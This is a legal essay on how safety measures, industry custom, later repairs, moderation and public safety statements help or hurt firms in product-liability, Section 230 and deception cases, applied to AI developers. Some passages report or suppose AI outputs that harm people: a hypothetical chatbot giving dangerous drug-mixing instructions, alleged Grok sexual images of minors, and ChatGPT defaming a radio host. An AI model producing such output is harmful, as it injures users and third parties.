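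A developer has a stronger defence if an informed customer chose to go without the safeguard. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in the bus company's yard. The company had declined a reversing alarm that the manufacturer offered as an option. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of its own use. A hospital that turns off a drug-information filter for its pharmacists might meet those conditions, but a teenager clicking through a settings page would not.

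### Whether the maker may point to its competitors

Toyota's manager had also testified that no competitor offered stability control on a 2005 pickup, even as an option. That would be ordinary evidence of custom in a negligence case, but its relevance is less obvious in strict liability, because a product can be defective even if every competing product is just as dangerous.

The California court allowed evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose. A maker may not use custom to show that it acted reasonably, since its conduct is not at issue. But Justice Kruger reasoned that competitors' separate design decisions may reflect their own research into safety, cost and function, and can therefore help a jury judge whether the maker's trade-off was sensible. Plaintiffs may also use custom to show that the product lacked something its competitors had. The evidence is not conclusive for either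 side, since a whole industry may have lagged, as the tug industry had in *The T. J. Hooper*. The judge can still exclude the evidence if it would mislead the jury, and must explain its limits to jurors if the opposing side asks in time.

Justice Dato agreed with the result but worried that jurors would have to guess why competitors had made their choices. He compared the evidence to telling jurors that the product had won a consumer award without telling them the criteria. The same worry applies to AI. If four developers all omit a filter, their agreement is informative if each tested it and rejected it for blocking too many harmless requests, but not if none wanted to be the first to annoy its customers. A trial judge may find it hard to tell which happened.

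Pennsylvania courts exclude such evidence. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Michael Sullivan fell when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed. He argued that a user could accidentally rotate the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge did not let the makers' expert testify that the scaffold met federal workplace safety rules and a national industry standard. When jurors asked to examine a sample scaffold, defence counsel first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

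Justice Mundy's lead opinion gave two main reasons for upholding the exclusion. First, Pennsylvania imposes strict liability even on a seller that took "all possible care", so proof of care is irrelevant. Second, compliance shows only that some outside body would approve of the product, which in her view distracts jurors from the product's characteristics. Under this approach, a developer could presumably still explain what its filter blocks and how often it fails, but it could not add that the filter meets a published standard.

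California has the better argument, at least if judges take the limits in *Kim* seriously. The jurors in *Sullivan* asked the judge whether the federal government checks every product on the market, and telling them to ignore the subject probably did not stop them from guessing. Pennsylvania's rule is also unusual and not very secure. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* notes that only three justices joined the lead opinion, while a fourth agreed with the result but thought the record was inadequate to settle the legal question.

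### Standards that arrive later

*Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008) concerned a man who died when a scissor lift tipped over. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed his family to use industry standards issued after the lift was made as evidence that a safer design had been feasible.

Using a later standard to show feasibility is easier to justify than using it to show what a firm should have known, because an industry may write down in 2027 something engineers could have built in 2025. The plaintiff still has to show that the technique existed at the earlier date. If a 2027 standard requires a filter based on a method invented in 2026, it doesn't show that a 2025 chatbot could have had that filter. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to come into court partly as benchmarks for feasibility, and because AI standards change quickly, many of them will be newer than the product at issue.

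### Rule 407, step by step

The strictest limits apply to improvements that the defendant itself made after the accident. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs them in federal court.

The judge first checks whether the measure came before or after the injury at issue. In 1997, the committee that drafts the federal rules clarified that the rule does not cover a change the maker introduced after selling the product but before the injury.

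The judge then considers whether the measure would have made the injury less likely. A new filter, a new warning or a stricter internal policy would count. An investigation into what went wrong generally would not, because it doesn't make anything safer by itself. Most federal courts also don't count measures taken by someone other than the defendant, because excluding evidence of them would not encourage the defendant to make repairs.

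If the rule applies, the plaintiff cannot use the measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The drafters wrote the rule partly because a firm might otherwise hesitate to make a repair that a lawyer could later show to a jury.

A careful defendant will try not to trigger the exception for disputed feasibility. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a snow thrower's maker conceded that it could have added certain safety devices but argued that they were not worth the trade-offs. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not put feasibility in dispute, so the jury should not have heard that the maker added such devices later. An AI developer can likewise concede that a filter was possible but argue that it would have blocked too many legitimate requests.

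Impeachment, meaning an attack on a witness's credibility, is the other main exception. Judges apply it narrowly because a later improvement could be used to contradict nearly any witness who defends the original design. They are more willing to admit the evidence when a witness exaggerates. In *Muzyka v. Remington Arms* (1985), the defence presented its rifle as the safest on the market, and the Fifth Circuit held that the jury should have heard about a design change made after the accident. Similarly, if a developer's engineer tells a jury that no chatbot could have been safer, the court may admit evidence of safeguards the developer added later.

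### California's exception

California's state courts, by contrast, allow evidence of later safety measures in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a crash on an off-road vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the maker had switched to malleable iron after the accident. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". The state's Supreme Court held that a strict liability plaintiff does not have to prove either, so the jury could hear about the switch to iron. The court also doubted that excluding such evidence does much to make mass producers improve safety, reasoning that a company selling thousands of vehicles will fix a dangerous part anyway to avoid thousands of possible lawsuits.

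*Ault* is still good law in California. The legislature has kept the wording of section 1151, and in 1984 the state supreme court extended the same reasoning to later warnings. Federal judges have excluded later safety measures as proof of a product defect since a 1997 amendment extended Rule 407 to such claims, and they generally apply the federal rule even when California law governs the rest of the case. The choice of court can therefore decide whether a jury learns about a new filter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and a company sued in its home state's courts usually cannot move the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives elsewhere.

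### One filter, two injuries

Suppose that in March a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions for mixing medicines, and she suffers liver damage. In June the developer adds a filter that blocks such answers. In September a second user is poisoned after following similar instructions from a pharmacy's app that still runs the version without the filter.

If the first user sues in federal court, she cannot use the June filter to prove a defect. She can use a February email in which an engineer proposed the filter, because the email came before her injury. She can also use the filter to rebut a claim by the developer that nobody could have built one by March. In a California state court, *Ault* would let her use the filter to prove a defect in her strict liability claim.

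Rule 407 does not help the developer against the second user, because the filter came before his injury. The developer already had a safer design for the same model running three months earlier, which is close to ideal evidence for the user. The developer would have to explain why the pharmacy's app didn't have the filter. If the app did have it and it failed, the user's case is harder, because he must identify a further improvement.

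The rule therefore gives a developer little reason to delay a repair. The eventual filter will count as a subsequent measure in every case about an injury that came before it, but each month of delay may bring another injury and another case to defend. The developer has good reason to install the filter everywhere at once.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best recent example of a jury hearing these arguments is a case about a Tesla crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's speed limit, and was doing 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who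 was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Much of the plaintiffs' case concerned safeguards that Tesla had already built. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let them turn on Autopilot on two-lane county roads like this one. The court added that the software held the car to 45 miles an hour on such roads unless the driver overrode it. A plaintiff can infer from that limit that the car could distinguish between types of road, and that Tesla could therefore have blocked Autopilot where the manual advised against using it.

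The driver monitoring raised a similar problem, because Tesla's use of it showed that the company recognised the risk of inattention, but also, through its records, how easily a driver could get round the monitoring. Autopilot shut off after repeatedly warning an inattentive driver, which the parties called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

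Tesla had a serious causation argument. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, and the plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. The judge still sent the main design claims to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle.

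In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) shows that the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

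Business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict punishes a company for introducing a safety feature. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to add location limits on Autopilot, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It says none of these was customary in 2019 and that the braking might have made cars stop for hazards that were not there. The groups conclude that Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, because the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needed these features.

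The point about braking is a proper risk-utility argument. The point about incentives is weaker because it treats Autopilot purely as a safety device. According to the plaintiffs, Autopilot also created a danger by making drivers complacent, and Tesla could have controlled that danger by monitoring drivers and limiting the roads where Autopilot could be used. A company that sells a convenient feature that adds a new risk can reasonably be expected to do more about that risk than a company that never sold the feature. AI developers are in much the same position when they give a chatbot a memory or let an agent use a web browser.

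The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of a defect. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but the Chamber says she should have used only Tesla's share, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

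### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has legislated on several points that American courts have not settled. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that users access over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

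A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements, and the needs of the product's intended users. If a claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory requirement designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. Meeting every requirement counts in the maker's favour but is not a complete defence.

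Breaking a voluntary commitment does not trigger that presumption, but it could still matter because courts also consider how the maker presented the product, and published safety claims affect what people are entitled to expect. The directive limits the use of later improvements as evidence of a defect more than *Ault* does, though it has no general exclusion like Rule 407. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came out afterwards, but it can take account of a recall or other safety intervention.

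The rules on evidence may change more in practice, since many European countries have nothing like American discovery. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If a developer fails to disclose what the court ordered, for example its test results on self-harm, the court presumes the product was defective. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but it will probably need those test results to do so.

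## Online platforms: moderation as evidence for and against the firm

In negligence and product cases, a safeguard is usually one piece of evidence for the jury to weigh. In 1995, however, a New York judge held that the safeguards used by Prodigy, an early online service, put it under a stricter rule of liability than a competitor that did less. Congress changed the law the following year.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

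The rule came from defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is responsible for it much as if it had written the letter itself. A bookshop or library, which only distributes what others publish, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe carried a newsletter called Rumorville, which the plaintiffs said had defamed them. A federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand that could not feasibly examine everything it carried, and ruled for the company without a trial. According to the Internet Library, a collection of case summaries, the plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements.

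*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, concerned posts on a Prodigy bulletin board that accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and presented itself as a service for families. Stratton Oakmont argued that Prodigy was a publisher, and much of its evidence consisted of Prodigy's safeguards: content guidelines, software that checked every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines and could delete posts. A Prodigy executive had also told the press that the service was like a newspaper.

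Prodigy replied that users posted 60,000 messages a day and that nobody could review them all by hand. The judge still held that Prodigy was a publisher, reasoning that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to more liability than CompuServe faced.

The two services were more alike than this suggests. CompuServe had editorial standards too, but left an outside company to apply them. Prodigy's contract said that Board Leaders were not its agents, but the judge looked at how closely Prodigy supervised them and held that the leader of this board was its agent.

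The judge also considered the objection that online services would now stop moderating. He thought customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra liability. That seems optimistic for a company receiving 60,000 posts a day, any of which could be defamatory. No appeal court reviewed his reasoning, because Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised, according to press coverage listed by the Digital Media Law Project.

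### Section 230 and its two protections

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the "grim choice" online services had faced. They could filter some posts and risk liability for whatever they missed, or filter nothing.

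Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Suppose a forum deletes a plumber's posts as harassment, and he sues over the customers he lost. The forum can rely on (c)(2), but the plumber can argue that it acted in bad faith because the moderator runs a rival firm. The court may then need evidence about the moderator's motives.

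Subsection (c)(1) has no good-faith condition. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Courts regard both removing a post and leaving it up as publishing decisions, so (c)(1) will often defeat the plumber's claim without any inquiry into the forum's motive. It can also defeat a claim by the person he harassed, who complains that the forum acted too late. Courts therefore decide most cases under (c)(1).

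Section 230 protects services that moderate badly and services that don't moderate at all. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230(c)(1) protects a service even after someone has told it about a defamatory post. A critical essay published by FindLaw argues that Congress was concerned with publisher liability like that imposed in the Prodigy case. On that reading, the CompuServe rule about knowledge could have survived. But courts largely followed *Zeran*, so a log of ignored complaints, which might have lost CompuServe its case, now does little to help a defamation plaintiff.

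Section 230 has also kept many moderation records private, because judges often dismissed claims before discovery. Such early dismissals may become less common in the western states. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will now have to go through long and costly litigation before they can end these lawsuits. That litigation will include discovery, so more plaintiffs will see what moderators knew and what they ignored.

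### Copyright and the missing filter

Section 230 does not limit copyright law, so a platform's efforts to stop users from infringing can still matter in copyright cases. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), entertainment companies sued two firms whose file-sharing software had lawful uses. The Supreme Court had held in a 1984 case about the Betamax video recorder that selling a device with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller responsible for customers' copying. The entertainment companies therefore needed evidence that the firms wanted people to infringe.

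Justice Sotomayor lists the evidence against the firms in *Grokster* in her separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The firms had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, ran businesses that depended on heavy use of the software, and had declined to build filters. But the *Grokster* court added in a footnote that failing to take steps against infringement could not establish this kind of liability on its own. The advertising gave a jury reason to think that the firms had left out filters because they welcomed the infringement. Without such evidence, the reason could have been that filters were expensive or didn't work.

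Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, had a policy against infringement. Over roughly two years, a monitoring company working for Sony and other music businesses sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection apparently used to share music illegally. By Cox's account, it warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until they telephoned. After 13 notices, the subscriber faced termination of service.

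Both sides used this policy as evidence. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It also cited statements by employees who did not want to lose revenue by acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an internet provider gets a safe harbour, a legal protection from some liability, if it adopts and reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers. In an earlier case about the same period, the Fourth Circuit had held that Cox did not qualify because it had not enforced its policy consistently. Cox therefore went to trial in the later case without that defence, and the jury found that it had wilfully infringed and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit set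 aside the damages but upheld the finding that Cox was liable for contributing to infringement.

In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. He added that Cox had "repeatedly discouraged copyright infringement" through its warnings, suspensions and terminations.

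Under this test, the 32 terminations helped Cox slightly, although they had looked weak when the question was whether it had done enough. Even a half-hearted policy is some evidence that a firm was not encouraging infringement, and Cox would probably have won without any policy. The Court did not need to decide whether the 98 per cent figure was right.

Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had removed the incentive Congress created for providers to act against infringers, because they now face little risk whether they act or not. Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing in future under such a rule. Thomas answered that the safe harbour only adds a defence, and that the statute forbids courts from holding a failure to qualify against a provider that denies infringing. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it gives Cox no legal reason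 to keep sending warnings.

### Imperfect removal of terrorist content

Sotomayor would have decided the case under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which the Court had applied in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The plaintiffs there blamed social media companies for an ISIS terrorist attack. They said the companies knowingly hosted ISIS propaganda, that their algorithms promoted it, and that the companies did too little to find and remove ISIS accounts.

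The Court rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. To aid and abet, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. The platforms had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services had only a remote connection to the attack. Weak moderation showed at most indifference, which is not enough to establish aiding and abetting.

But how much a firm knows can still matter. Sotomayor thought Cox lacked the necessary intent partly because an infringement notice identified a connection, not the person using it. The infringer might be a teenager in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She contrasted this with someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, who could be liable for aiding the shooting. An AI developer often knows which account asked a question, what it asked and how the model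 answered. If monitoring software identifies a user who is planning a particular attack, and staff read the conversation and let him continue, *Taamneh* will protect the developer less than it protected Twitter. The plaintiff would still have to prove culpable help, but the developer could not argue, as Cox could, that it didn't know which user was responsible.

### Promises to users

A platform can lose the protection of Section 230 by making a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Barnes's former boyfriend put up a fake profile of her with nude photographs. Yahoo's director of communications promised Barnes by telephone to see to its removal personally. Yahoo did nothing, and Barnes sued on two theories.

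Barnes argued first that Yahoo had undertaken to remove the profile and had done so carelessly, a version of the voluntary undertaking doctrine. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred this claim because removing content is what publishers do. Her other theory was promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on. Section 230 did not bar that claim because Yahoo's duty came from its promise to Barnes, and a firm can make a promise about moderation without doing any moderating.

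*Bride* applied this reasoning to statements made to every user. Yolo was an anonymous messaging app that worked inside Snapchat and was marketed mainly to teenagers. It told new users that it would ban people for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The plaintiffs said it never did either. Yolo had no more than ten staff for ten million active users. One plaintiff asked Yolo to unmask her bullies and got no answer. Another user, Carson Bride, searched for a way to identify the people harassing him before he died by suicide in 2020. His mother later wrote to Yolo's address for law enforcement, and the message bounced.

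The Ninth Circuit let the misrepresentation claims proceed after asking where Yolo's alleged duty came from and what it required. Section 230 bars claims based on a duty that a firm can meet only by moderating content, but this duty came from Yolo's promise. The court expressly left Yolo free to argue that its statements were warnings to bullies, not promises to their victims.

Yolo never made that argument because it had stopped defending the case, but the trial judge considered it anyway. Goldman (2026), in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, describes how the plaintiffs twice sought a default judgment without success. In May 2026 the case was dismissed by the judge, who could not say what counted as "inappropriate usage" or how bad a message had to be before Yolo had to act. The warnings also addressed bullies as "you", and the judge saw no sign that Yolo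 was promising anything to anyone else. An earlier ruling had suggested that the statements might be puffery, or sales talk too vague to rely on.

Goldman, a law professor, regards this as proof that the appeal court gave the families false hope. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024), from a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, called the 2024 decision crucial for users. Both views can be right, because the decision stops a platform from using Section 230 to escape a real promise, but most safety language isn't a real promise. Yahoo's director made a real promise when she named one profile, spoke to the person it harmed and said what she would do. By contrast, in a 2026 case about fraudulent investment advertisements, a federal judge read Meta's terms of service as duties for users, with only "aspirational" language about what Meta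 itself would do to prevent fraud.

A developer that publishes "we are committed to keeping teenagers safe" therefore risks little under this line of cases. A statement such as "We will notify a parent within an hour if our system detects a risk of suicide" is much closer to what Yahoo said, and also more useful to a parent. Lawyers have a reason to prefer the vague version, as they do with internal rules in negligence cases.

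### Claims about design

A plaintiff can also try to blame the platform's design instead of relying on a promise. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. Two teenagers died in a high-speed crash moments after using the filter, and their parents sued for negligent design. The parents alleged that Snap already had warning from news articles, an online petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit.

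The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap had made the filter and the danger came from driving fast, whether or not the teenagers ever sent a message. In *Bride*, the same court rejected a design claim based on Yolo's anonymity, because the harm came from what other users wrote. Meta has used the same distinction to challenge a 2026 verdict in Los Angeles, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

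Section 230 limits which safer designs a plaintiff can propose. Snap could have removed the speed filter without reading anyone's messages, but a plaintiff who says Yolo should have screened messages better is asking for moderation, even if the lawyer calls it product design.

A claim for failure to warn can fall on the permitted side of that line. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owners of a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to lure women to fake auditions and rape them. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because the owners could have warned users without removing anything. Yolo faced only a general risk of bullying, and the court would not require it to warn users. As with Cox, the outcome depended partly on how specific the firm's knowledge was.

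### Why the same moderation can help or hurt

In these cases, what the claimant had to prove mattered more than how well moderation worked. Stratton Oakmont had to show that Prodigy controlled its bulletin boards, and moderation supported that claim because it is a form of control. Moderation weakened Sony's case against Cox because it suggests that a firm does not intend its subscribers to infringe, which is what Sony had to show. For the Yolo families, the important evidence was what the company had said, though its tiny staff made it easier to believe that the company never meant to do what it promised.

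If a platform keeps a list of accounts its software flagged for fraud, the list helps rebut a claim that the platform wanted fraudsters as customers. But if a later victim says the platform knew about a particular fraudster and failed to warn users, the list may be the victim's best evidence.

The same reasoning should apply to AI developers when a claim depends on knowledge, intent or a promise. Developers have a weaker case than platforms for the broad protection of Section 230(c)(1), because it covers only information that somebody else provided. A firm loses that protection for material it helped to create or develop, even in part.

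### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

A developer can argue that its chatbot only remixes other people's writing and that the user supplied the prompt. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says the remix argument should fail if the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Many harmful answers also depend on details of one user's life, which no earlier author could have written about.

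In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. A federal judge in California addressed the question in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, who had lost money in a share scam promoted on Facebook and Instagram, alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the advertisements' text and produced some of the images. The judge accepted that scammers had inspired the language but called it "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026), and he refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230.

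On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which victims of a similar scam alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 barred that claim because the scammers had written the false statements themselves.

*Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and in June the judge dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims. Its reasoning on Section 230 is still persuasive. If Section 230 does not cover an advertisement that a model helped a scammer write, it is hard to see why it would cover an answer that a chatbot composed in full. According to Techdirt, a Munich court took a similar view under German law, treating Google's AI summaries as Google's own content and ordering the company to stop making false claims about two publishers.

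Disputes over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, may produce a clearer American answer. Three teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make such material, the first case of its kind according to Stanciuc (2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Blaming the user may not bring xAI within Section 230's protection, because more than one party can help create the same image.

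*Bouck* is also a warning for developers that monitor conversations automatically. The judge thought that even a quick look at the advertisements would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that software, not people, had reviewed them, but the judge would not let Meta deny knowledge because a program had done the first check. Goldman fairly objects that the judge never properly considered when a machine's scan amounts to knowledge. If scanning alone were enough, a firm would be treated as knowing about everything it scanned and could avoid this by not scanning, which is close to the choice that Prodigy faced. A better rule would depend on whether the software flagged the item and what the firm had arranged to happen next.

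Without Section 230, a developer has to defend its output under ordinary law, where its safeguards may help. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. By contrast, Prodigy's efforts to control what appeared on its service exposed it to a defamation claim, because they led a judge to class it as a publisher. Unlike Walters, a family bringing a strict product liability claim does not have to prove fault. In such a case, the same work on reducing errors might mainly show that OpenAI knew about the problem.

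## Safety statements as deceptive claims

The families who sued Yolo lost because a judge thought the app's warnings were too vague to be promises to them. A government that sues over deception has an easier task because it does not have to prove a promise to anyone in particular and can sue before anyone gets hurt.

### What the government has to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, meaning material statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement or omission as material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do, and the agency presumes that express claims are material. The FTC also considers the overall impression a firm's statements create, so a firm can deceive people even if every sentence is literally true.

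In the earlier example, a developer's published framework required four weeks of outside testing, but the developer released a model without it. The injured patient had to show that the testing would have stopped a particular criminal. The FTC would have to show only that the framework required the testing, that the developer skipped it, and that customers cared about testing. It could win even if the model had never harmed anybody, because the law protects the customer's choice. A hospital that picked this developer over a more careful rival did not get what it chose, even if the model works well.

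A firm also needs evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of advertising the software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The agency did not have to find anyone the software had misidentified. A developer that advertises a model as unable to help anyone build a weapon would likewise need test results to support the claim.

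Most states have similar statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state's attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost anything, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. That requirement could be difficult to meet for the four nonprofit groups suing five AI companies over similar incidents in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A judge decides claims under this statute without a jury.

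### Four kinds of safety statement

The legal risk of a safety statement depends mostly on whether anyone can check it.

Vague self-praise carries the least risk. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, "We take misalignment seriously." That statement would be hard to disprove with any document, and courts usually treat such language as puffery. A firm loses some of that protection if it adds details that make the praise sound like a factual claim.

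A statement of aim, such as OpenAI's 30-minute target for monitoring alerts, is a little riskier. It would be misleading if OpenAI had no system capable of meeting the target, or if its engineers had already concluded that they would never meet it. Missing the target once would not make the statement deceptive.

A statement of present practice, such as "we monitor every training run", is either true or false. Such statements are dangerous partly because companies change their practices faster than they update their websites. If a team starts a new kind of run that the monitoring software does not cover, the statement becomes false.

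Even a measurable promise can be hard to use as evidence of deception. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power) over four years to research on controlling highly capable AI. According to Tokenfeed, a minor news site, Florida alleges that the company gave safety only 1 to 2 per cent of its computing power. The two percentages may not measure the same thing. If OpenAI's computing power has grown tenfold since the pledge, 2 per cent of the new total equals 20 per cent of the old one. Florida would have to establish which total the pledge referred to and how much computing power OpenAI used for the research.

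Breaking a promise does not by itself make the promise deceptive. To prove fraud, a plaintiff normally has to show that the firm never meant to keep the promise. Under consumer protection law, it can be enough to show that the firm continued to repeat the promise after it had stopped keeping it.

### Twitter's passwords

The FTC's first case against Twitter shows that even fairly loose wording can lead to a deception claim. Twitter's privacy policy told users that the company used "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" to protect their information. In January 2009 a hacker ran a password-guessing program against an employee's account, whose password was a common dictionary word in lower case, and gained administrative control of Twitter. Somebody then used Barack Obama's account to offer his followers a chance to win $500 worth of petrol.

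According to the FTC, Twitter had given almost all its employees this kind of control and had not taken ordinary precautions, such as locking an account after repeated wrong password guesses. The privacy policy never mentioned passwords, but the agency argued that it implied at least reasonable security.

Twitter settled without admitting fault and paid no penalty, because the FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first deceptive statement. The resulting 2011 order barred the company from misrepresenting its security for 20 years. The government later accused Twitter of targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had supplied to secure their accounts. Because this allegedly violated the order, the government could seek a penalty, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022. Most FTC privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have seldom decided how much the agency may read into a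 general assurance.

### The tobacco companies' research pledge

In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), the broken assurance concerned a research programme. After studies linking smoking to lung cancer frightened customers in the early 1950s, the leading American cigarette makers ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers in January 1954. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and pledged to pay for research into tobacco and health under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

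The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under RICO, the federal racketeering law, alleging that they had run a joint fraud for decades. Judge Gladys Kessler agreed after a nine-month trial without a jury. The industry's research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had funded reputable scientists. But she found that it largely avoided studying whether cigarettes cause disease, and that industry lawyers had selected some of its "special projects" to help the companies in court. Meanwhile, the companies cited the research programme as proof that they were seeking the truth and that the question was still open. A federal appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

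The line about health being paramount might have passed as puffery by itself, but the judge could compare the pledge of independent research with the companies' files. The government also had to prove that the companies intended to defraud people, a heavier burden than the FTC has under Section 5.

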